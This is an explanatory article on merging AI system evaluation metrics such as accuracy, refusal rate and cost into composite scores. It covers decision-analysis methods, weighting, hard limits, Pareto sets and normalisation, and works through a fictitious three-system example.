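# Combining several performance metrics into one score with multi-criteria decision methods

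## What it means to merge several metrics into one score

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a branch of operations research, the mathematical study of practical decisions. It deals with choices that involve several conflicting criteria. *Multiple Criteria Decision Making, Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Wallenius, Dyer and colleagues, 2008) gives as typical cases siting a new airport, selecting a computer network and deciding which nuclear power plant to decommission. Choosing an AI system is a similar problem. An evaluation usually yields several numbers for each system, perhaps its accuracy on a set of questions, the share of harmful requests it refuses, and what it costs to run. These numbers come in different units, and the system that does best on one often does poorly on another. A buyer still has to pick one system, and a journalist or a regulator may want to know which is best overall.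 One way to meet these needs is to combine the metrics into a single number, called a composite score.

Wanting a single number is reasonable, and not unique to AI. In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators of national progress to complement gross domestic product (GDP). The group recognized that when one indicator improves and another deteriorates, a dashboard doesn't show whether the country is better off overall. GDP is narrow, but it is a single figure that people can quote and compare. The group therefore recommended adding a few headline numbers to the dashboard in time, but its members could not agree on which ones. They noted that there is no universally agreed method of aggregation and that different assumptions can lead to markedly different results.

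### Three systems and no clear winner

Systems A, B and C are fictitious, as are their results.

| System | Accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | $0.20 |
| B | 78% | 85% | $0.60 |
| C | 60% | 95% | $1.20 |

Decision analysts call each thing they compare an alternative, and each dimension of the comparison a criterion. A metric measures performance on a criterion. The decision matrix is a table of these measurements, with one row per alternative and one column per criterion.

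One alternative dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose a fourth system had an accuracy of 75%, refused 80% of harmful requests and cost $0.70 per task. B would dominate it, so a buyer who cares only about these three criteria could rule it out without deciding which matters most. None of the original three systems dominates another. A is more accurate and cheaper than B, but B refuses more harmful requests, and the same pattern holds for A against C and for B against C. The alternatives that no other dominates form the Pareto set, which Opricovic and Tzeng (2004), in *Compromise solution by MCDM methods*, call the noninferior set. Here it contains all three original systems.

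Dominance depends on which columns are in the matrix. Without the refusal column, A dominates both its rivals, so the choice is hard only because the matrix includes refusals. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (UK Government Analysis Function, 2024) works through a case in which two of six options are dominated, but it advises against discarding them yet because the matrix leaves out cost and a dominated option might be cheaper.

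The buyer can identify the Pareto set by measurement alone. But to rank A, B and C, somebody has to decide how many points of accuracy, or how many cents, an extra point of refusals is worth. Every overall ranking of these three systems depends on a value judgement of this kind. More testing can inform that judgement, for example by showing how much harm follows when a system complies with a bad request, but can't replace it.

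### The baseline result

The simplest way to express the judgement is to put the columns on a common scale, multiply each by a number and add the results. The first step, normalisation, can assign 0 to the worst value in each column and 1 to the best, with the rest placed in proportion. B's accuracy is 18 points above the worst value, in a range of 30, so it scores 18/30 = 0.6. Its refusal rate scores 15/25 = 0.6. Lower cost is better, and B is $0.60 cheaper than C in a range of $1.00, so it scores 0.6 on cost too.

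| System | Accuracy | Refusals | Cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |

A weight is the number by which the formula multiplies a scaled metric. With three weights that sum to 1, the composite score of a system is

score = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × refusals + w₃ × cost,

where the three metrics are the scaled ones. The last column of the table sets every weight at one third. Call this the baseline result: A first with 0.667, B second with 0.600, C last with 0.333. Other scalings of the same data change the winner, and so do other formulas.

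A comes first despite having the worst refusal rate of the three. Its zero in that column loses it a third of the available score, but its top marks for accuracy and cost keep it ahead. This is compensation, where a formula lets strength on one criterion offset weakness on another. B gets no credit for having no bad column. Whether the outcome is sensible depends on the use. A buyer whose system will only ever see harmless requests can accept it, but one who regards a 70% refusal rate as disqualifying would want a method that does not let a low price make up for it.

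Equal weights are a judgment about trade-offs, even though they can look neutral. With equal weights in the baseline, a loss of 25 points in refusals is exactly offset by a gain of 30 points in accuracy or a saving of $1.00 per task. Only some buyers would accept these trade-offs.

Any of the three systems can rank first on the same data and with the same formula, depending on how much weight someone gives to refusals. A has the top scaled value on both accuracy and cost, and C has the bottom value on both. If w is the weight on refusals, A scores 1 − w, C scores w, and B scores 0.6 whatever the weights are. A wins when w is below 0.4, B wins when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and C wins when it is above 0.6.

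### Two traditions

Two bodies of work supply methods for scores of this kind, and they grew up around different purposes.

Multi-criteria decision analysis starts with a decision maker, whom Wallenius and colleagues assume to be a person, or a group acting as one, choosing among alternatives on two or more criteria. They suspect that the most important part of the work is helping that person think about the problem. Much of the early theory concerned utility functions, which represent a person's preferences as a formula. Another line of work measures each alternative's distance from an ideal. Yu, in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems* (1973), introduced a "utopia point" for a group of people and studied the decisions that come closest to it under various definitions of distance. Opricovic and Tzeng trace the idea of a compromise solution to that paper and to Zeleny's 1982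 work. Hwang and Yoon's TOPSIS (1981) and Opricovic's VIKOR (1998) rank alternatives by their closeness to an ideal, and TOPSIS also takes account of their distance from the worst case. In the example, the ideal point would be a hypothetical system with 90% accuracy, 95% refusals and a cost of $0.20.

This tradition divides the work fairly strictly between analysts and decision makers. As Opricovic and Tzeng describe it, analysts generate and evaluate the alternatives and compute a ranking. The decision makers, often public officials, set the criteria and supply the preferences. If they reject the result, the analysts gather new information and begin another round.

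Official statisticians and international bodies use much of the same arithmetic to publish a number about countries for anyone who cares to read it. The Human Development Index, which the UN Development Programme has issued since 1990, is a famous example. In the version that Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, describes, it adds up rescaled figures for life expectancy, schooling and the logarithm of GDP per head. Such indices multiplied, and a review in 2006 cited more than 160 of them. At a workshop in 2003 the people who build them asked for international guidelines. The result was the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a joint work with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. "Composite indicator" is this tradition's name for a composite score, and the handbook sets out an "ideal sequence" of ten steps for making one:

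1. Theoretical framework: define the thing to be measured and its parts.
2. Data selection: choose indicators that are sound, measurable and relevant.
3. Imputation of missing data: estimate the gaps and state how reliable the estimates are.
4. Multivariate analysis: study how the indicators relate to one another.
5. Normalisation: make the indicators comparable.
6. Weighting and aggregation: decide what each indicator counts for, and whether to allow compensation.
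7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: vary the earlier choices and see how far the scores and ranks move.
8. Back to the data: find out which indicators drive a good or a bad result.
9. Links to other indicators: compare the composite with existing measures.
10. Visualisation: present the results clearly and accurately.

The steps are not fully independent. In the baseline, equal weights (step 6) equated 30 points of accuracy with 25 points of refusals because step 5 had rescaled each column to run from its worst value to its best. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* (2025) revises the sequence by making weighting and aggregation separate steps and adding a check, after aggregation, for indicators that dominate the score or barely affect it.

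### Who sets the weights

The two traditions can use an identical formula and still differ on whose preferences go into it.

In decision analysis, the weights come from the people who will make the decision. The Government Analysis Function has the analyst elicit them from a small, named group of "decision stakeholders". The output indicates what those people should choose if they are consistent with the preferences they have stated, so two buyers with different weights can reach different answers without either being wrong. *HugSelect* (2026) applies this approach to selecting foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). It draws the criteria from the user's query and bases the weights on the user's constraints. In its running example, a user wants a text-generation model with a permissive licence. Those two requirements get a weight of 0.25 each, the file format gets 0.20, and perceived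 efficiency and perceived reliability get 0.15 each.

The producer of a published ranking has no single user whose priorities could set the weights. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use software tools in long financial tasks, ranks 13 models by the unweighted mean of nine normalised metrics. Another language model, acting as judge, scores six of the nine, so those six carry about 67% of the weight. That share comes from the number of judged metrics, not from the needs of any particular bank or analyst. Weighting schemes that balance the groups of metrics changed the order only by one swap in the middle of the table, but a reader could not have known this from the equal weights alone.

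GDP is a composite that adds up quantities of goods and services, using market prices as the weights. Economic theory explains when those prices are defensible and how to correct them when they are not. But Ravallion argues that theory and practice offer little guidance for newer indices, so their producers are essentially free to choose both the variables and the weights. Readers rarely examine those choices as closely as the country rankings. Composite scores for AI systems seem to be in the same position, because buyers pay for whole systems and no market sets a separate price on a point of accuracy or a point of refusals.

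Suppose a website publishes the baseline result, which ranks A first, B second and C third. A firm that sorts product photographs might give refusals a weight of only 0.1. A then scores 0.9, B 0.6 and C 0.1, so the firm should choose A. A helpline for teenagers might give refusals a weight of 0.7. C then scores 0.7, B 0.6 and A 0.3, which is the reverse of the published order. The published table would serve the helpline badly, even though every number in it is correct.

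The OECD considers composite scores valid as long as the whole process is open and the builder states the objectives at the outset. It acknowledges that "weights are essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them, and that a composite may disguise serious failings in some dimensions if its construction is not transparent. Some critics would stop at the separate indicators because they consider any weighting arbitrary, but a reader who must choose one system from a dashboard still has to weigh those indicators against each other, without help and perhaps without noticing.

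Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, ask that weights be explicit enough for public scrutiny and that they respect people's preferences about the dimensions. Any publisher can make its weights explicit, but respecting preferences is harder when readers disagree, as the photograph firm and the helpline do, because no single set of weights will satisfy both. If the publisher prints the decision matrix beside the score, the helpline can at least recalculate the score with its own weight of 0.7.

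## Deciding which metrics to combine and which to treat as limits

With the helpline's weight of 0.7 on refusals, a system needs a large advantage on other metrics to make up for a poor refusal rate, but the formula still allows it. If the helpline would never use a system that complies with three in ten harmful requests, it needs a rule that excludes A, however cheap and accurate A is. So before anyone chooses a formula, someone has to decide which metrics get a weight, which get a limit, and which to leave out of the comparison.

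### What the score is for

The OECD advises people who build indexes to start from what they want to measure rather than from the indicators they already have. Its example is an innovation index that combines research spending with the number of new products. Spending is an input, so if the aim is to measure innovation performance, the index should include only the products, perhaps per unit of spending. An evaluator of AI systems would make the same mistake by rewarding a system for reasoning at length. Long reasoning may well produce better answers, but the accuracy metric already measures that improvement, and the time it takes is a disadvantage.

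A single score can be good enough for deciding whether to deploy a system but not for deciding what to fix. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a team accepts a system if it scores above 0.8 on RAGAS, a measure for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. If the system scores 0.7, an engineer can't tell from the score what to fix. The paper proves that every score that varies continuously with quality has this problem once a system has two or more stages that can fail separately. A gain in one stage can cancel a loss in another, so different faults can produce the same score. In the running example, a system with scaled values of 1 for accuracy, 0.8 for refusals and 0 for cost would average 0.600, the same as B, but its developer would have quite different work to do.

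### Screening before scoring

A buyer who wants to choose a system can work in this order:

1. Remove every system that breaks a hard limit.
2. Remove every system that another one dominates.
3. Combine metrics only for the systems that remain.

Suppose the buyer sets a floor of 75% on refusals. A scores 70%, so it drops out even though it won the baseline. B and C pass, and B wins because it scores higher than C on the baseline scale. The fourth system from earlier would also pass, but B dominates it.

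The order of the first two steps usually makes no difference. If B dominated a system but broke a limit on refusals, that system would refuse no more than B does, so it would break the limit too. The order can matter when a limit applies to something outside the matrix. Suppose the law requires the buyer to keep data in one country, and the fourth system's provider can do that but B's can't. A buyer who had already discarded the fourth system because B dominates it would lose a usable option. Applying the limits first avoids this.

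The buyer also has to decide whether to keep refusals in the score once every remaining system meets the floor. If refusals beyond 75% bring no benefit, the buyer can drop the column. B then dominates C because it is more accurate and cheaper, so the buyer needs no weights. If refusals above the floor still have value, the column stays, and the choice between B and C still depends on its weight.

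*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies limits before ranking the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. Each proposed action must pass five levels of checks, which cover the completeness of the record, the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the authority to act and the physical consequences. A model can correctly diagnose a cooling failure in a reactor and still fail if its proposed action relies on a suspect flow measurement. Actions that pass every level are ranked by usefulness, and the rest get no overall score.

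### Why a heavy weight is not a limit

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that weighting a metric in an average cannot replace setting a limit on it. The paper concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a lost minus sign matters far more than a misread letter in a paragraph of text. For any weighted average of two or more metrics, one system can score higher than another yet be worse on the critical metric. Lonkar calls this "compensatory masking".

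The proof constructs such a pair. Every metric is on a scale from 0 to 1, the weights are positive and sum to 1, and the critical metric has weight w. System X scores 0 on the critical metric and 1 on all the others, so its weighted average is 1 − w. System Y scores b on every metric, so its weighted average is b. Because w is less than 1, we can choose a b above 0 and below 1 − w. X then has the higher average, although Y is better on the critical metric.

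The baseline result is an instance of this, with refusals as the critical metric, A as system X and B as system Y.

A heavier weight on the critical metric does reduce the shortfall that an average can hide. X's advantage on the other metrics can add at most 1 − w to its score, while a shortfall of d on the critical metric lowers it by w × d. X can therefore win with any shortfall smaller than (1 − w)/w. With a weight of one half or less, that range covers the whole scale. With a weight of 0.9, the limit is about 0.11, or just under 3 points of refusals on the baseline scale. A buyer might tolerate a shortfall that small, but a weight of 0.9 also makes C the winner, with an accuracy of 60%. A weight heavy enough to work like the floor keeps rewarding refusals far above the floor and leaves little weight for the other metrics.

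The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how often they occur among real systems. Lonkar allows composite scores to be used for ranking systems that have passed a separate check for acceptability, but not for deciding which systems are acceptable.

### Floors, budgets and caps

Masking occurs in practice. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four language models on five investment-banking tasks and graded them from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions. For high-stakes work, Ahuja recommends an average of at least 4.0 and no dimension below 3, with any grade of 0 or 1 disqualifying. The table below applies the two minimums to the grades from Ahuja's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with all dimensions weighted equally.

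| Model | Average over five tasks | Average on company profiles | Lowest dimension on company profiles | Tasks on which the model meets both minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.64 | 4.05 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.51 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.44 | 4.48 | 4.00 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.24 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 has the lowest average of the three leading models, but it is the only one that meets both minimums on every task. Sonnet and Opus reach the required average on company profiles, but both score 2.67 for usefulness to a decision-maker, which is below the floor of 3. The clause about grades of 0 and 1 would be redundant if it applied to the same numbers as that floor. It matters if reviewers check individual documents, since grades of 5, 5 and 1 average 3.67 and would meet the floor.

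*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) also sets a minimum for each dimension, and it offers two ways to handle cost and latency. A team can subtract weighted terms for them from the quality score, or it can set a budget for each and pick the highest-quality system within both. Any cost saving raises a system's score when cost is a weighted term, but savings below the limit make no difference under a budget, so a budget suits a buyer who has a fixed amount to spend and no use for money left over.

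Their case study concerns a legal nonprofit whose software drafts reports on racial disparities in sentencing. The team compared 11 model configurations with weighted terms and chose Claude Opus at a high reasoning setting, which took 55 seconds per report. A limit of 50 seconds would have excluded it and left three configurations. The best of these by average quality was Opus with reasoning turned off, which took 40 seconds and scored 0.92, the same as the chosen configuration.

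When the team evaluated its chosen configuration on more reports, the average was again 0.92. With a floor of 0.80 on every dimension, the configuration would have failed on comparing statistical methods (0.74) and on stating the limits of the data (0.75). The team had not set floors in advance, and Komarla and Szymanski count this against their own exercise. The framework has teams set floors before scoring so that nobody can choose a threshold to fit the result. The team decided to keep working on the system instead of releasing it.

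Limits suit metrics on which rare failures do great harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) leaves safety out of its overall score for this reason and treats it as a hard constraint. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have an excellent average score. For other metrics, the buyer can ask whether any improvement elsewhere would make up for missing the limit. If the buyer can name one, a weight would express that trade-off better than a limit.

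*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) presents an index of whether AI agents are ready for use that enforces limits but still scores agents that violate them. If an agent triggers a blocking condition, such as a prohibited use, the index caps its score slightly below the threshold for review, so the agent can't pass. The capped score can mislead, however. If the threshold were 70 and the cap 69, a blocked agent with excellent results would appear beside agents that scored 69 on their results alone, and readers could tell them apart only by a separate mark.

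### What a sharp threshold costs

A limit makes the result change abruptly at the threshold. With a floor of 75% on the refusal rate, A is excluded at 74.9%, but at 75.0% it qualifies and wins with a score of 0.733 on the baseline scale. No cost saving can make up for the missing tenth of a point, even though refusals trade against cost at the ordinary rate once A meets the floor. Few buyers have preferences that change so suddenly.

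*OR-License* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on planning and scheduling problems, deliberately counts a solution as feasible only if it passes every test case for its problem. A solution that fails one case therefore counts the same as one that fails them all. This reflects how a customer would use the software, since a single program has to respect the constraints in every case. But the resulting figure doesn't distinguish an agent that nearly succeeds from one that fails completely, a difference that matters to anyone trying to improve the agent.

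Measurement error makes the jump worse. Suppose the evaluator tested A on 200 harmful requests and A refused 140. A 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate runs from about 64% to 76%, so A might in fact meet the floor. With 2,000 requests at the same refusal rate, the interval would run from about 68% to 72%, and A would clearly fail. If the evaluator simply compares the measured rate with the floor, a system whose true rate is exactly at the floor will pass about half the time.

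Lonkar recommends that a system pass only if the upper confidence bound on its error rate lies below the limit. Even a system that makes no errors in testing then needs a large sample to pass. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound. After 100 cases without an error, the bound is still about 3%. Showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 cases without an error.

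The requirement rises when a system must meet several limits. Keeping the total risk of wrongly passing a limit at 5% across five limits means allowing 1% for each, which takes about 4,600 clean cases per limit. Cases that resemble each other, such as invoices from one supplier, provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. With a requirement this strict, a good system can fail because it was tested on too few cases. That is reasonable only where accepting a bad system does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

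Adding more cases doesn't help if the graders disagree. In the sentencing study, human experts gave the reports 0.96 for stating the limits of the data, while the AI judge gave them 0.75, so the reports would pass a floor of 0.80 only if the experts graded them. In Ahuja's study, GPT-5.5 gave average grades 0.3 to 1.1 points lower than Sonnet did, which makes the required average of 4.0 harder to reach when GPT-5.5 is the judge.

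### Counting the same thing twice

The metrics that stay in the formula may overlap. ACT Treasury, the finance department of the Australian Capital Territory, warns project teams that overlapping criteria lead to double counting. The OECD points out that if two metrics track each other closely and have weights w₁ and w₂, the quality they both measure has a weight of w₁ + w₂.

This can change the winner of the running example. Suppose the evaluator adds a second test of harmful requests, and all three systems get the same scaled values on it as on the first. Each of the four columns now has a weight of one quarter. A scores (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5, C also scores 0.5, and B wins with 0.6. The weight on refusals has risen from a third to a half, although nobody decided that they matter more. Averaging the two refusal tests first and then giving each criterion a weight of one third restores the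 baseline. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* does the same with two measures of whether an agent takes similar steps on repeated runs.

*Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) ranks nine classifiers of cervical cell images by the equally weighted average of eight metrics. Albzour and Lam chose equal weights partly to avoid subjective preferences between groups of metrics. But three of the metrics measure discrimination, which is how well a model tells the cell types apart, and five measure the reliability of its stated probabilities. Equal weights on the metrics therefore favor reliability, which gets 62.5% of the total weight.

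The five reliability metrics can form one group or several. Two measure calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Two are losses that penalise a model for giving the right answer a low probability. One measures whether a model's errors fall among the cases it is least sure of, which matters if doctors will review those cases.

| What the metrics measure | Number of metrics | Share with equal weights on metrics | Share with two equal groups | Share with four equal groups |
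|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | 37.5% | 50% | 25% |
| Calibration | 2 | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Probability losses | 2 | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Errors among unsure cases | 1 | 12.5% | 10% | 25% |

Grouping makes the priorities visible, but somebody still has to choose the groups. Going from two groups to four halves the weight given to discrimination. In this study, that change has little effect on the ranking. A recalculation from the published values gives the same order of all nine models with two groups, and the same top two with four.

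Third place is less secure. Two of the discrimination metrics, accuracy and macro-F1 (which averages performance over the cell types), are near duplicates here and agree to three decimals for eight of the nine models. When Albzour and Lam dropped either one, ViT-Tiny in third place and DenseNet121 in fourth swapped positions. Their original scores were only 0.787 and 0.781, and dropping either of two reliability metrics also swapped them, so the order was fragile anyway. Still, ViT-Tiny's narrow lead depended on counting nearly the same thing twice. The top two models never changed, and the final choice was a combination of them.

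Correlation alone doesn't prove that a metric is redundant, though it does affect how much influence each weight has. In the OECD's example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they may capture different aspects of how firms adopt technology. Similarly, the cervical study's two calibration metrics and its measure of errors among unsure cases all concern reliability, but EfficientFormerV2-S0 had the best calibration on its worst cell type and the worst result for errors among unsure cases. An evaluator who had kept only one of these metrics would have badly misjudged that model. Two correlated metrics should both stay if a buyer would care when they disagree. They can share a group so that keeping both doesn't double their weight.

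### When a table is enough

Screening out options that miss a limit may leave few to score. In the running example, a floor of 75% on refusals and a budget of $1.00 per task leave only B. The floor alone leaves B and C, and the buyer has to decide whether C's extra 10 points of refusals are worth losing 18 points of accuracy and paying $0.60 more per task. Most buyers could decide this from the table more easily than they could choose three weights.

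A publisher can also report the metrics in a table without combining them. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) considers this choice for the accuracy requirement in the EU AI Act. Merging the metrics allows a single acceptance threshold, but the merging method then determines how much each metric counts, sometimes without anyone having decided it. Reporting them separately keeps the individual results visible. The paper leaves open whether to merge at all.

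Publishing only the Pareto set is one way to shorten a long results table without choosing weights. In the cervical study, this cuts nine models to three at the published precision: Swin-Tiny, TinyViT-5M and EfficientFormerV2-S0. EfficientFormerV2-S0 ranks eighth on the composite score and stays only because it leads on one calibration metric. Each added metric gives another system a chance to stay in this way, so with dozens of metrics the Pareto set may exclude almost none of them.

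## Putting the metrics on a common scale

If several systems remain after screening, an evaluator has to put their metrics on a common scale before adding them. The baseline's normalisation method gave 0 to the worst value in each column and 1 to the best. *Addressing Methodological Sensitivity in MCDM with a Systematic Pipeline Approach* (2025) cites a survey that found 31 normalisation methods, and studies in which the choice of method affected 20% to 40% of final rankings.

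Some metrics don't need rescaling. The OECD gives the example of an index made up entirely of percentages of firms, where rescaling would only lose the information in the percentages.

### Six formulas

The table lists six methods and the scores they produce for the three systems with equal weights. In the formulas, x is a system's value on a metric where higher is better. The minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation are those of the column.

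| Method | Scaled value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max over the observed systems | (x − min) / (max − min) | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.333 |
| Min-max with fixed goalposts | (x − low) / (high − low) | 0.833 | 0.777 | 0.650 |
| z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | 0.324 | 0.162 | −0.487 |
| Division by the best value | x / max | 0.912 | 0.698 | 0.611 |
| Vector normalisation | x / √(sum of x² over all systems) | 0.670 | 0.576 | 0.406 |
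| Ranks | (number of systems − rank) / (number of systems − 1) | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

The goalposts in the second row are 0% and 100% for accuracy and refusals, and $2.00 and $0 for cost. All six methods rank A first, B second and C third, but A's lead over B varies widely.

Min-max scaling over the observed systems makes every column run from 0 to 1. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that do data science, uses it to combine results from competitions with different metrics. The weakness of min-max is that the two most extreme systems set the scale for all the others. If somebody added a system that cost $20.20 per task, A, B and C would all score at least 0.95 on cost, and the column would hardly separate them. The OECD describes a remedy used in the Environmental Sustainability Index, which is to set any value below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th to the nearer of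 the two. That works for a hundred countries, but four systems are too few for those percentiles to be meaningful.

Fixed goalposts are minimum and maximum values chosen in advance. The Human Development Index, for example, uses goalposts of 20 and 85 years for life expectancy (UNDP, *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes*, 2025). Benin's life expectancy of 60.8 years therefore scores (60.8 − 20)/(85 − 20) = 0.628, regardless of life expectancy in other countries.

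A z-score is the number of standard deviations a system is above or below the average. Unlike min-max scaling, z-scores give every column the same spread. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, point out that no linear rescaling can give all columns both the same range and the same spread, so a builder has to choose between them. They also expect z-scores to work less well when a few values lie far from the rest. Scores from different years are hard to compare if the mean and standard deviation change between editions.

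Dividing by the best value is easy to explain, since B's score just means its accuracy is 87% of A's. But the method needs a sensible maximum, which some metrics, such as processing speed, don't have. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates AI benchmarks, divides such metrics by 1.25 times the best observed value to leave room for improvement. The factor of 1.25 is arbitrary, but at least 19 of the top 20 benchmarks stayed in the top 20 under every alternative tested.

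Vector normalisation, which TOPSIS uses, divides each column by the square root of its sum of squares. Like dividing by the best value, this preserves the ratios between systems' scores. But the results have no obvious meaning. B's 0.585 for accuracy, for example, is neither a share of the best value nor a position between two endpoints.

Converting scores to ranks prevents outliers from distorting the scale, but it also discards the size of every gap between scores. *RouterArena* (2025) compares routers, which are programs that send each query to one of several language models. It orders them by their average rank on up to six measures. On its main measure, third place leads fourth by 0.0001 and eleventh leads twelfth by 0.2055, but each gap counts as one place.

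### Metrics where lower is better

Lower cost is better, so its scale must be reversed before it is combined with the other metrics. *TML-Bench* changes the sign of lower-is-better metrics and then applies min-max scaling, which gives (max − x)/(max − min). Each cent saved then raises the score by the same amount. A z-score also needs only a change of sign. For vector normalisation, the table above uses 1 minus the scaled cost.

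Dividing by the best value is harder to adapt to metrics where lower is better, such as cost. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024) lists the formula min/x, which gives the cheapest system 1 and a system at twice the price 0.5. The table uses this formula, which is not linear in cost. Cutting the cost from $1.20 to $0.60 raises the scaled value by 0.167, while a smaller cut from $0.60 to $0.20 raises it by 0.667. If the evaluator used 1 − x/max instead, A's lead over B would shrink from 0.214 to 0.103.

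With min/x, the ranking can depend on whether the evaluator records a rate or its complement. Suppose the evaluator records the share of harmful requests that each system complies with, instead of the share it refuses. The values are 30% for A, 15% for B and 5% for C, and lower is better. Observed min-max gives the same scores as before. Division by the best value now gives 0.167, 0.333 and 1 for this metric, so the composite scores are 0.722 for A, 0.511 for B and 0.611 for C. C now ranks above B, although the systems and the test results are the same.

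### Skewed costs and saturated metrics

Costs of AI systems can differ by factors of a hundred or more. The 12 routers in *RouterArena* cost between $0.07 and $14.02 per thousand queries, and the leaderboard's goalposts are $0.0044 and $200. On a scale of plain dollars, every router would score between 0.93 and 1. *RouterArena* therefore takes logarithms first:

scaled cost = (log₂ 200 − log₂ x) / (log₂ 200 − log₂ 0.0044).

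The two ends are about 15.5 doublings apart, so each doubling of the price lowers the scaled value by about 0.065. GPT-5, at $14.02, gets roughly 0.25, and a router at $0.15 gets 0.67. *SCOPE-Router* (2026) uses the same formula for models that handle images and text, but takes the ends from the range of costs in its own sample.

Taking logarithms spreads out the values, but it also changes what the score rewards. UNDP takes the logarithm of income because each extra dollar probably does less to expand what people can do as income rises. Benin's income of $3,806 per head scores 0.550 on the logarithmic scale and would score 0.049 in plain dollars. The same reasoning may not hold for a company's bill. Cutting the cost per task from $1.20 to $0.60 saves twice as much money as cutting it from $0.60 to $0.30, yet a logarithmic scale treats the two cuts as equal. In the baseline, taking logarithms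 would lower B's scaled cost from 0.6 to 0.387 and its composite score to 0.529. A buyer who cares about the number of dollars saved has no reason to accept that change. Zero also has no logarithm, so a free system would need special treatment.

A saturated metric, on which nearly every system does well, causes the opposite problem. *Selected multi-criteria decision-making methods and their applications to product and system design* (2024) explains that when the values in a column are close together, dividing by the maximum leaves them all near 1, but min-max still stretches them from 0 to 1. Suppose three systems answer 98.0%, 98.5% and 99.0% of 1,000 questions correctly. Dividing by the best gives 0.990, 0.995 and 1, so the column barely affects the result. Min-max gives 0, 0.5 and 1, so one point of accuracy counts as much as the whole range of any other column. The standard error of that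 one-point gap is about half a point, so the gap could be luck. Z-scores amplify small gaps in the same way. Fixed goalposts avoid this, as does dropping the metric if nobody cares about the remaining differences.

### What each kind of number permits

Whether a formula makes sense also depends on what the numbers mean. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by the changes that leave their information intact. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that because inches and centimetres are equally legitimate units of length, an analyst should use only statistics that stay the same when the units change. Three of Stevens's scale types matter for composite scores.

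| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that do no harm | Suitable scaling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any that keeps the order | Ranks | Grades of "poor", "fair" and "good" |
| Interval | Order and size of differences | x to ax + b, with a above 0 | Min-max, z-scores | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Also ratios, with a true zero | x to ax, with a above 0 | All six methods, and logarithms | Cost in dollars |

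Opricovic and Tzeng worked out which normalisations survive a change of units. Suppose every value x becomes ax + b, with a above 0. The min-max value becomes

((ax + b) − (a·min + b)) / ((a·max + b) − (a·min + b)) = a(x − min) / (a(max − min)),

and a cancels, which leaves the original value. Under vector normalisation, b stays in both the numerator and the sum of squares. Vector-normalised values therefore survive a change from x to ax, such as dollars to cents, but not the addition of a constant.

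Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. Three temperatures are enough to show the effect:

| Scaling | 10 °C (50 °F) | 20 °C (68 °F) | 30 °C (86 °F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, either unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Vector, from Celsius | 0.267 | 0.535 | 0.802 |
| Vector, from Fahrenheit | 0.415 | 0.564 | 0.714 |

Switching to Fahrenheit shrinks the gap between the coldest and warmest values from 0.535 to 0.299, so temperature would count for less in any composite. Dividing by the best value has the same defect.

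Such a change can change which option wins. In Opricovic and Tzeng's example, a novice climber compares three mountains on risk and altitude, with equal weights. With risk graded from 1 to 5 and altitude in metres above sea level, TOPSIS picks the lowest and safest mountain. With the same risks graded from 6 to 10 and altitude in kilometres above the foothills, it picks the middle one. With min-max scaling, TOPSIS picks the middle one both times.

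Most AI metrics have a natural zero, but Elo ratings, which some leaderboards compute from votes between pairs of answers, do not. If the best model is rated 1,400, dividing by the best rating gives a model rated 1,200 a score of 86%. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would raise that score to 92% without changing the predicted result of any contest. An evaluator should therefore use min-max or z-scores for Elo ratings instead of dividing by the best rating.

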